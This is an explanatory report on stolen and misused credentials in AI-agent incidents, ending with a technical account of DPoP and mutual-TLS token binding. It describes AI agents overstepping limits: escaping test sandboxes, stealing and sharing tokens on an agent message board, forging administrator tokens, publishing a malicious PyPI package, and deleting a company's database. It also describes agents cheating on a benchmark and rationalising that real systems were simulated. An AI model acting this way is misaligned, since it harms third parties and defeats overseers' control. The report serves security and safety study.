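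The attacker relied heavily on AI agents. Cooper and colleagues describe "a contest of agent speed" and, citing Wiz, report that the attacker used models altered to no longer refuse harmful requests, run by a program similar to ARTEX, a framework for automating attacks. With the source code, many agents could look for weaknesses in parallel. Agents plausibly made the attack faster, but outsiders can't measure by how much, and a company that has just lost its customers' secrets has some reason to emphasize the attacker's strength.

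Railway's customers incurred about $740,000 in fraudulent AI charges, according to eSecurity Planet's *Railway Breach Leads to $740,000 in Fraudulent AI Charges* (2026). That averages about $7 per workspace across 100,000 workspaces. If the typical victim lost a few hundred dollars, as some OpenCode users did, the thief used keys from only a couple of thousand workspaces. The other workspaces may have held no AI keys, or their owners may have replaced the keys in time.

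#### Northflank and Trigger.dev

Northflank, another hosting company, published its warnings as events unfolded. According to its *Status Page* (2026), a threat alert from Wiz arrived at 11:43 UTC on 30 October, and engineers installed a first fix 19 minutes later. The company told customers at 13:40 to replace their environment variables, and at 13:58 to assume that the intruder had decrypted all of them. By 15:12, several customers had confirmed that someone had used their AI keys. Northflank later noted that the internet addresses involved resembled those in Wiz's report on the wider series, which suggests a connection. Northflank has not described how the intruder got in or whether agents helped.

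Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers, released the least information. Allam (2026), the company's chief technology officer, writes in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker reached some organizations' environment variables, and that the company has blocked the exploit and emailed the owners. Allam doesn't mention AI agents or say how long the attacker had access.

### WorkOS, where the intruder was an agent

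An incident at WorkOS, which sells login software to other companies, came to light in the same week as Northflank's and at first looked like part of the same wave. In *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published on 2 November, WorkOS reported that someone had used an AI-assisted attack framework against an internal sales tool, and discussed the rise of attacks by agents.

Four days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) instead attributed the intrusion to an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's isolated test environment. The researcher had been using ARTEX to run cybersecurity benchmarks and had not meant to involve WorkOS. After reading the first notice, the researcher came forward with timestamps and other evidence, which an independent forensics firm matched to WorkOS's logs. The researcher confirmed that they had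 deleted the data and had not shared it.

The agent got in with a weak credential that WorkOS's developers had meant for testing on their own machines. The agent didn't have to steal the credential because it was predictable, and the tool that accepted it was reachable from the internet. The agent first used the credential on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. WorkOS took the tool offline after an employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system. The agent had obtained business contacts, summaries of sales calls and support conversations. Unlike in the other cases, WorkOS reported no theft of customers' tokens, but it replaced the credentials of the connected services as a precaution.

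WorkOS could not tell from its logs whether an agent was working for a criminal or had left its benchmark environment. If the researcher had said nothing, the incident would probably have been recorded as another malicious attack. The same uncertainty applies to any count of "agentic attacks" that relies on recognizing the tool.

### Malicious packages on developers' machines

Programmers' computers hold credentials for code hosts, cloud services and AI providers, and they run a lot of code written by strangers. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software, a package could run commands when someone installed it. Whoever controlled a popular package could therefore search for these credentials on the computers of people who installed the latest version.

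On 26 August 2025, attackers who had stolen the Nx project's npm publishing token released tampered versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software. Malware in these versions collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other secrets, then posted them in public repositories with names beginning "s1ngularity" under the victims' GitHub accounts. GitGuardian counted 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

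The malware also used any AI coding tool it found on the machine, such as Claude Code or Google's Gemini command-line tool, to look for files likely to contain secrets. This was a hand-over, since the agent used its access for an outsider. It probably made the search easier more than it expanded what the attacker could reach, because malware running under the user's account could already read most of the same files. An agent can follow a general description of what to look for, so the attacker doesn't have to list every location in advance.

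npm removed the packages within hours, and GitHub took down the public repositories the next day. Neither measure cancelled the stolen credentials, and anybody who had come across those repositories could have copied what was in them. Within days, attackers were using stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. For each victim, the danger ended only when someone revoked the tokens.

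Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared on npm in September 2025, used stolen tokens to spread itself. When it found a token for publishing on npm, it released infected versions of the victim's other packages, which infected more machines and yielded more tokens. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said the worm compromised over 500 packages. A second wave in November left stolen secrets in more than 25,000 public repositories. There were far fewer victims, because the worm could create many repositories under one account. Further variants followed in 2026.

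The first version of Shai-Hulud searched for secrets with TruffleHog, a free scanner that Larsen and colleagues had recommended to Drift's victims a few weeks earlier. It apparently did not use an AI agent. Its spread depended on publishing tokens that worked from any machine and often never expired. In December 2025 GitHub, which owns npm, cancelled the registry's older type of token, which never expired, and limited the lifetime of new publishing tokens.

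### Sessions stolen from browsers

Infostealers are malware that steals credentials from ordinary users. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes how people install them by accident, for example inside a tampered copy of a popular video game. The malware then copies session cookies and other tokens from the browser, which a thief can load into another browser to skip the login.

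Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined one batch of this stolen data that someone released free on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. The batch came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. The researchers searched it for credentials to AI services and checked how many had expired by the day of release.

The batch contained 44,791 unique JSON web tokens, a common format for signed, self-contained tokens. Okta judged that 555 of them, about 1.2%, were probably logins for AI services. It also found 2,937 encrypted tokens of a related type, most of them set by OpenAI. Across both types, 1,843 tokens had not expired. Okta doesn't say which tokens it included in that count, but if it counted only the 555 and the 2,937, just over half were unexpired.

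Okta counted ordinary session tokens separately. Some of the results were:

| Provider | Unique tokens | Unexpired on 2 August | Share unexpired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 |

Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting Google's tokens, which appeared on 71% of the machines. Google uses one login for all its services, so a token from someone who only uses Gmail would also count. Anthropic's tokens, which are clearly for an AI company, appeared on about 7% of the machines. A Google token may be more useful to a thief, since it can also open the user's email.

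An unexpired token may still fail because the provider has cancelled the session or the user's company accepts logins only from certain internet addresses. Okta did not report testing whether the sessions worked. The study's best-supported count is of the 24 API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter that TruffleHog found to be still valid. These keys were stored in plain text on infected machines. Okta notes that newer infostealers look specifically for the configuration files of AI tools, where an agent's keys are often kept.

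The study can't show how common such thefts are, because criminals gave this batch away as an advertisement. They may have kept the most valuable accounts for paying customers, or the batch may have been picked over already. Okta sells a product that detects stolen sessions, but its main recommendations, short-lived tokens and spending limits, don't depend on buying it. It also mentions binding sessions to a device, which belongs with the protection of private keys.

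### What thieves do with the credentials, and how fast

Stolen access to AI models is easy to sell. Okta found vendors who offer weekly or monthly subscriptions to stolen data, and software that searches the data for AI service sessions. Gizmodo describes Telegram listings for discounted access to Claude, Cursor and ChatGPT. The account owner is billed for the buyer's usage. Okta cites bills of nearly $1 million for one organization and $25,000 for a software architect, and an AI testing organization that lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen API key.

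Wiz saw the same thing at companies whose cloud credentials had been stolen. In two cases that Bot Mutiny cites, intruders made about 2.5 million requests to Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers access to many AI models, and ran up about $100,000 in charges. The requests averaged four cents each, so no single one would stand out, but someone monitoring the volume would notice it.

Some of the demand may come from companies that train their models on the answers of a competitor's model, a practice called distillation. Cooper and colleagues believe that Railway's attacker wanted AI keys to sell for this purpose. OpenCode called its breach "related to a large-scale distillation attack" without explaining how. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic had said in September 2026 that the labs behind such campaigns used harvested API keys, among other means. The three companies' accounts are consistent,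 but nobody has publicly traced a key from one of these break-ins to the training of a particular model.

Other thieves use credentials to get more credentials, as in the Drift and Shai-Hulud cases, or to take data for extortion, as Icarus did.

The time from theft to use varies a great deal. Three and a half hours after the first alert at Northflank, customers were confirming that strangers had used their keys, though the theft may have happened earlier. In the Dragos study, a thief tried some of the decoy keys within hours of receiving them. Stolen browser sessions can circulate for much longer, and Okta found many still valid months after malware had collected them. A one-hour expiry time would have made most of that old data worthless. It would do less against an intruder who remains inside a company's systems and can copy each new token as it arrives, as the code planted at Klue could.

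## Agents that used or shared credentials without permission

In 2026, AI agents at several companies found and used credentials that nobody had given them, with no outsider directing them. In the largest case, agents that OpenAI was testing obtained credentials for much of the internal infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Anthropic then found four smaller cases in its own tests. Outside of testing, a coding agent used a token it found in a file to delete the main database of a company called PocketOS.

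### OpenAI and Hugging Face

There are two detailed accounts of this incident. One is a technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes what three outside researchers found in about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI let them work in its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

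Most of the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called the flag. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox and switched off the safeguards that normally block dangerous requests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. About 95% of the agents in the break-in ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model.

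#### One login for many agents

Agents in the sandbox needed to install software, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and gave many agents the same login to it. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note there asking other agents for a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board. The login already let the agents write files, so they didn't have to break into anything, but they were still misusing it because OpenAI had provided it for installing packages.

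On 26 June, agents exploited a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens to turn the shared login into an administrator token. The token's signature was genuine because Artifactory had signed it. An agent then used the token to create a permanent administrator account. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test.

OpenAI found the administrator account on 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had crashed Artifactory. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving the shared login to new workloads. By 8 July, agents were leaving each other messages on the rebuilt service. To do this, the agents needed only the minimal permissions for installing packages, according to Wijk and colleagues.

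#### Tokens that belonged to strangers

The agents had begun using other people's tokens in May. On 13 May an agent looking for a file used a Hugging Face user's token that was already public. On 26 May agents found six such tokens and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this activity to the July break-in.

In July the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. One of them found a dataset on Hugging Face that might help with the test, but the dataset's owner approved each reader by hand. The agent asked on the message board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

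About a day later, on 10 July, another agent found 14 user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It checked that they gave write access and posted them on the board. Wijk and colleagues say the agent found two working credentials. OpenAI's figure of 14 is probably more reliable because the company had direct access to its systems, while the outside researchers relied heavily on summaries written by AI agents.

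Once the tokens were posted, agents in other test runs could act as these Hugging Face users without searching for a token themselves. When one agent wanted access to a restricted dataset, it chose a stolen token from an account that looked well established, because the dataset's owner seemed more likely to approve a request from that account.

These tokens still worked even though they were publicly visible on the site that had issued them. An automatic check like GitHub's or holder binding might have prevented their misuse.

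#### Production credentials

Early on 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that caused a Hugging Face server to return its own settings. These included production credentials, which the company's live services use to reach one another. Within half an hour, credentials from the server were on the message board.

Agents in separate runs then reused the credentials. One GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset, without having to break into the server the credential came from.

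Each system the agents entered contained more secrets. By 13 July they had database credentials, a key to Hugging Face's private network, tokens for its internal messaging, a key to its code repositories and dozens of API keys for outside services. They had also run commands on 41 workers, the programs that process users' datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Narrow permissions limited what one GPT-5.6 agent could do after it obtained the temporary credentials of a machine that ran one of the workers. The agent could read information about that machine and the worker on it, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for broader listings and for stored secrets.

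Another agent, on a different worker, had a token that let it read an access-management tool's secret. It used that secret to list about 54 systems and gain administrator-level read access to an entire cluster of machines. Both agents had broken into the same part of Hugging Face, and the main difference was how much access each credential gave them.

#### The signing keys

The agents also forged tokens. On 12 July, an agent used signing material taken from Hugging Face to forge a token for the company's storage service, and downloaded a private 731-megabyte file from a user's account. On 13 July, agents stole the issuer signing key of OpenAI's Artifactory and used it to forge an administrator token.

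Six days later, agents running on another unreleased model found that key during a different test run. The earlier agents had left it in a part of Artifactory that anyone could read without logging in, along with the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. The new agents forged a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. Cancelling the first forged token would not have prevented this.

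From there, the agents used further flaws to reach OpenAI's cloud systems. They read 956 secrets from the company's central store, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI had received an alert at 12:03 that day. The agents read the secrets at 14:43, according to the technical report, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37.

#### How it ended

Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Some noticed that their tokens had stopped working, and one announced it on the message board. Many other agents had already stopped running, all at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine.

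Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reports that the company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their own tokens. The company knew that AI agents had carried out the intrusion but did not know whose they were. Like WorkOS a few months later, it initially assumed the agents belonged to an attacker. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

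On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files its agents had stored with another company and contacted Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which suggested that the companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

OpenAI then removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. Deleting accounts does not disable a stolen signing key, but OpenAI also blocked the research sandboxes from using Artifactory and later removed it from the sandboxes.

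### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth case, and its longer assessment covers all four.

In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Each run used a single agent. Like OpenAI, Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards it adds to released models.

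The case that worries Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. The model found setup instructions that told the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. To register, it needed an email address, and it thought it needed a phone number to get one. It tried and failed to pay for a number using credentials for online payment processors. It eventually found a free email service and published the package.

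Fifteen real systems installed the package. One was a scanner at a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the scanner's credentials to a collection point that Claude had set up, and Claude used them to get into the company's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but as with the malicious npm packages of 2025, removal did not revoke the leaked credentials.

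Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Over four runs it extracted credentials for the company's applications and infrastructure and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise included it.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, partly by reading credentials from an exposed debugging page. It stopped when it identified the system as real. In the fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied that case in the same depth as the others.

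Anthropic found that the first three incidents it reported involved only basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The affected companies it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

Before it discovered these incidents, Anthropic had seen milder versions of this behavior and described them in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. In one example from Anthropic's assessment, Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials, though a single example doesn't show how often the model did this.

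### PocketOS

PocketOS provides software to car-rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent from Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry says the agent had been working on a task in the staging environment, a separate copy of a system that developers use for testing.

The database was hosted by Railway, the company whose customers lost secrets in a break-in that October. In a post quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*, PocketOS's founder says the agent searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. The founder had not known that it also allowed everything else PocketOS could do through Railway's interface, including deleting stored data, and says Railway gave no warning.

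The agent sent an ordinary deletion request with a valid bearer token. Abdelwahab reproduces the request in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which gives Railway's side. Railway could not tell from the token that PocketOS had meant it only for domains.

Railway recovered the data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway also changed its interface so that users can undo a deletion for 48 hours, as they already could on its website. The company is also improving how users limit a token's scope, according to daily.dev's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a summary of Railway's post.

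This looks like misuse through error, since nothing in these accounts suggests that the agent meant to harm PocketOS. Railway could have prevented it by offering narrower tokens, PocketOS by keeping the token out of its files, and the agent by asking before it used a credential that nobody had given it for the task. The Daily WTF criticizes both companies. Delayed deletion is the most dependable remedy because it works even when the token is too powerful and the agent is wrong.

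### Persistence, recklessness or something worse

OpenAI says the Hugging Face incident happened because its agents were cheating on a test and would not give up. It calls this misaligned behavior in an "outlier scenario", brought about by impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which (22%) no model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, which suggests that most of the agents started looking for a way around the rules when they could not succeed within them.

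The agents' stated reasons for attacking Hugging Face mostly fit this explanation. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
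| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labor | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels in detail, but interest in the scorer is so common that moderate labeling errors would not change the main result. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags, but believed the scorer would reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and passed. They attacked Hugging Face partly because they were mistaken about how OpenAI would grade them.

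To gather information for the others, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test. Persistence at their own tasks does not explain this. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and it thinks they carried this habit over to the message board.

This also makes it harder to distinguish a misaligned agent from a compromised one. No outsider steered these agents, but many acted on messages from other agents, much as an agent does in a prompt injection. Some treated the board as an authority on credentials. One agent with access to a cloud company's credentials reasoned that it was free to try them outside Hugging Face because no other agent had objected.

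The agents generally understood that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. A few limited what they did. One had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines and declined to do so, but it kept using other stolen credentials. The researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. One of those agents had noticed exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not its task.

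OpenAI also found that training had made such behavior more common. In one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more often over time, and OpenAI had sometimes rewarded them for results they got that way. The model had therefore learned not only to keep trying, but also that going beyond the tools it was given could earn rewards.

In July, Anthropic described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation. But its later assessment concludes that the models showed recklessness and biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet was simulated.

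Anthropic tested the explanation that Mythos 5 mistook the systems for a simulation by restarting its run from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. This is good reason to doubt that a sincere mistake caused the behavior. The internal research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because it kept attacking in most of the reruns.

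An agent that pursued a hidden goal or set out to deceive the people in charge of it would be worse. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to conceal evidence. Wijk and colleagues found many attempts to fool the automated scorer but little reasoning about deceiving people. There were exceptions, such as an agent that gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's code a harmless-looking description. The 66 agents' interest in infrastructure or credentials doesn't show whether they had hidden goals, because both are useful for almost any goal, including passing a test.

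The evidence therefore fits agents that pursued their tasks, or one another's, and did not treat a lack of permission as a reason to stop, but it can't exclude something worse. The outside researchers did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and their analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argues that the report should therefore not be called independent. The researchers state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Some of their findings are also unflattering to OpenAI, which makes the report more credible.

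METR doesn't regard the Hugging Face case as a one-off. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. These incidents cover much more than credential misuse.

Both developers stress that customers use their models with safeguards that these tests lacked. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and surrounding software of its released products reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with one of its models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. A separate monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor also accepted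 the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a hundredfold reduction, if applied evenly, would still have left about seven. One agent was enough to find the 14 tokens and post them for the rest. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

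The PocketOS incident is another reason for caution, because the agent was a commercial product doing ordinary work. Filters that look for hacking would have had little to detect, since the agent sent a single valid request to delete a database.

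## How a token is tied to its holder: DPoP and mutual TLS

When an agent posted other people's Hugging Face tokens on the message board, any agent that read the board could use them, because a service can't check whether the sender of a bearer token is its rightful holder. With holder binding, the authorization server ties the token to a key pair, and the service accepts the token only from a caller who shows control of the private key. The OAuth standards call this demonstration proof of possession.

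Two methods are in practical use. With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the client signs a short statement about every request. With mutual TLS, the client proves control of the key once, when it opens the encrypted connection.

### Getting a DPoP token

DPoP suits clients that cannot keep a client secret, such as an application in a browser or a coding agent on a laptop. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, add it to the normal OAuth exchange. If GitHub accepted DPoP, the triage agent would get its token like this:

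1. The client creates a key pair and keeps the private key. It doesn't need a certificate.
2. The maintainer approves the agent as before, and the client receives an authorization code.
3. The client sends the code to the authorization server with a DPoP proof, a small signed document that contains the public key.
4. The authorization server checks the signature with that public key. A valid signature shows that the client controls the matching private key.
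5. The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the access token, signs the token and returns it with the type "DPoP" instead of "Bearer".

The fingerprint is a SHA-256 hash, the result of a calculation that turns any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a feasible way to find a second key with the same hash. In a self-contained token, the fingerprint appears in a field called `cnf`, for "confirmation", under the name `jkt`:

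`"cnf": {"jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I"}`

When a token is a random string with no readable content, the resource server queries the authorization server about it and gets the fingerprint in the response.

The client must check the token type it receives. If the type is "Bearer", the access token is not bound to the client, and a client that depends on that protection must discard the response. An authorization server may also deliberately issue a bearer access token and bind only the refresh token, which is useful while the resource servers cannot yet check proofs.

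A public client's refresh token must be bound to the same key, so the triage agent's client has to send a proof from that key each time it renews its access. A confidential client's refresh token isn't bound this way, because the client already has to authenticate to the authorization server. If it authenticates with an ordinary client secret, a thief who copies both the secret and a refresh token can send a proof made with a new key and receive an access token bound to that key. Companies that store tokens for many customers usually run confidential clients, so DPoP doesn't protect their refresh tokens from a thief who also has the client secret.

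The authorization code can leak too, so the client can send the key's fingerprint when it requests the maintainer's approval. The authorization server then rejects the code unless the proof in step 3 is signed with the same key.

### The proof that goes with each call

Suppose the agent decides to label issue 12 as a bug. Its program sends GitHub a request to edit the issue, with two extra lines (shortened here):

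`Authorization: DPoP Kz~8mXK1EalYznwH…`

`DPoP: eyJ0eXAiOiJkcG9wK2p3dCIs…`

The first line contains the token and the second contains the proof. The client makes a new proof for every request, even when it retries a failed one. Each proof specifies its type and signature algorithm, includes the public key, and has up to six more fields, each of which prevents a different kind of replay.

| Field | Value in the example | Replay it prevents |
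|---|---|---|
| `jti` | A random identifier | Sending the same proof twice |
| `htm` | PATCH, the web's method for editing something | Using a proof for reading an issue to change it |
| `htu` | The address of issue 12 | Using the proof at another address or another service |
| `iat` | The time the client made the proof, 10:00:00 | Using an old proof, for example one found in a log |
| `ath` | A SHA-256 hash of the access token | Using the proof with a different token bound to the same key |
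| `nonce` | A value that GitHub sent recently | Using a proof that someone made in advance |

To catch a repeated proof, the server stores the identifier (`jti`) of every proof it has seen. It can delete an identifier once the proof's creation time (`iat`) makes it too old to accept. Fett and colleagues recommend accepting a proof for only seconds or minutes. A service that receives 10,000 requests a second and accepts proofs for one minute would have to store 600,000 identifiers. Several servers often share one address, and unless they also share their stored identifiers, each could accept the same proof once.

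The `ath` field matters when one client holds tokens for several people. A company that hosts agents might use the same key for two maintainers' tokens. Without `ath`, someone who captured a proof made for the first maintainer's token could use it with the second maintainer's token.

A nonce is a value that the server chooses and the client cannot predict. The server may reject the first request and send a nonce with the rejection. The client then retries with a proof that includes the nonce, which adds a round trip. The server can send later nonces with successful responses, so an agent that makes frequent requests rarely needs another retry.

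When the request arrives, GitHub's server checks that it contains exactly one well-formed proof of the right type, signed with an acceptable algorithm. It verifies the signature with the public key inside the proof and compares the method, address, time and any nonce with the expected values. It also checks that the token's hash matches `ath` and that the public key's fingerprint matches `jkt` in the token. The server may do these checks in any order, but it must refuse the request if any fails.

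### What a thief can do with the token

Now suppose the agent quotes its token in a public comment, and a stranger tries to edit issue 12 with it. The stranger can create a new key pair and write a proof with the right method, address and time. They can also fill in `ath` correctly, because it is just a hash of the token. The signature will verify because the proof contains the stranger's own public key.

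The request still fails because the fingerprint of the stranger's key does not match the one in the token. The signature shows only that the sender controls some key, and the fingerprint in the token identifies which key the sender must use.

Other attempts fail at other checks:

| What the stranger sends | Result |
|---|---|
| The token alone, labeled as a bearer token | A server that supports DPoP must reject it |
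| The token, with a proof that names the agent's public key | The signature fails, because the stranger cannot sign with the agent's private key |
| The token, edited to contain the fingerprint of the stranger's key | GitHub's own signature on the token fails |
| The token, with one of the agent's proofs from an old log | The creation time is too far in the past |
| The token, with new proofs made using a copy of the agent's private key | Every check passes |

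The result in the first row depends on whether the server supports DPoP. An older server that doesn't would probably ignore the fingerprint and accept the token as a bearer token. This makes it easier for a company to introduce DPoP gradually, but a thief can still use the token at any server that accepts it and has not been upgraded.

The last row describes the most important limit. If a program keeps the private key in an ordinary file next to the token, malware that copies one will probably copy the other. DPoP gives almost no protection against this theft, though it still protects a token that leaks without the key, for example through a log or a conversation. Keeping the key in hardware that signs with it but never reveals it removes this weakness.

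WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) describes the theft of a bound token as "a non-event" and gives as examples a careless log entry, a malicious browser extension and a compromised web application. That is about right for the log entry, but an extension or application that can run code as the client may be able to use the key as well as the token, which would make the theft serious.

### What DPoP does not cover

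A DPoP proof covers the method and address of a request but not its body. On GitHub, a program can label or close an issue using the same method and address, changing only the body. Somebody who intercepts the triage agent's request and changes its body could therefore close issue 12 with the agent's proof. The interceptor would have to be at a point where the traffic can be decrypted, such as a proxy, and forward the altered request in place of the original. The server's record of used identifiers wouldn't prevent this, because the altered request would be the first to use the proof's identifier.

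The proof also leaves out the query, the part of a web address after the question mark, which often contains search terms. Fett and colleagues left these parts out deliberately because programs and proxies can make small changes to a request in transit, so a signature over all of it would often fail for harmless reasons. They rely on ordinary encryption to protect the rest of the request and allow developers to add more fields to the proof.

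This gap is wider for agents that use MCP. Arcade, which sells software for connecting agents to tools, shows a tool call in the July 2026 version of the protocol. The client sends the call to the MCP server's general address and puts the tool's name in the body and in separate headers. A standard DPoP proof doesn't cover the body or those headers. Calls to read an issue and to delete a repository could therefore have the same method and address, and their proofs would differ only in the identifier, the time and any nonce.

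Someone who controls the client for a short time can also make proofs in advance, since the client chooses the time in `iat`. For example, an intruder who gets onto the maintainer's laptop for a minute can't copy the private key out of its hardware, but can use it to sign proofs. If the server accepts each proof for one minute and the token lasts eight hours, 480 proofs with different times would be enough to keep editing issue 12 from another machine until the token expired. With MCP's single address, the same 480 proofs could cover every tool.

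`ath` limits this attack by tying each proof to one access token, so the proofs stop working when that token expires. The intruder could use a stolen refresh token and another proof made earlier to get a new access token, but could not have made proofs for the new token before it was issued. A server nonce is the better defense, because the intruder can't sign a value before the server chooses it. Fett and colleagues advise services that don't use nonces to avoid issuing long-lived DPoP tokens. They make the nonce optional, however, so a service can support DPoP and still accept proofs made hours earlier.

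A nonce does not stop an attacker who can keep running code as the client. While the client is online, that code can request a new proof for each call and use it on the victim's machine or elsewhere. If the authorization server doesn't require the user to approve again, the code may also be able to start a new OAuth exchange and have the new token bound to the attacker's own key. That token would keep working after the victim's computer was switched off.

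Binding also does not stop a prompt injection like the one in the GitHub MCP case, because the program around the model signs a harmful call just as it signs any other.

Binding also ties a token to a key rather than to a particular agent. Otsuka and colleagues point out that the same agent configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. If those instances share one private key, any of them can use a token bound to it, much as OpenAI's test agents could all use one login.

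### Mutual TLS

TLS is the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. Normally only the server identifies itself, by presenting a certificate, which is a signed document containing its public key. In mutual TLS the client presents one too. Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, a standard from February 2020, use the client's certificate to bind tokens:

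1. The client connects to the authorization server. During the handshake, the opening exchange that sets up encryption, it sends its certificate and signs part of the exchange with its private key.
2. The authorization server issues an access token that contains a SHA-256 fingerprint of the certificate. The fingerprint goes in the same `cnf` field that DPoP uses, under the name `x5t#S256`.
3. To use the token, the client opens a connection to the resource server with the same certificate, and again signs part of the handshake.
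4. The client sends its request and token over that connection. The resource server compares the certificate's fingerprint with the one in the token and rejects the request if they differ.

An attacker who has only the triage agent's token can connect with a different certificate, but the comparison in step 4 will fail. Copying the agent's certificate doesn't help, because it doesn't contain the private key needed to sign the handshake. Replaying a recorded handshake also fails, because each handshake includes new random values from both sides. For the same reason, an intruder cannot prepare handshakes in advance, which is possible with DPoP proofs when the server requires no nonce.

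The client can make and sign its own certificate instead of buying one or getting one from its company, because the resource server needs to check only that the certificate matches the token, not who issued it. So a coding agent on a laptop could in principle use mutual TLS without anyone setting up certificates for it.

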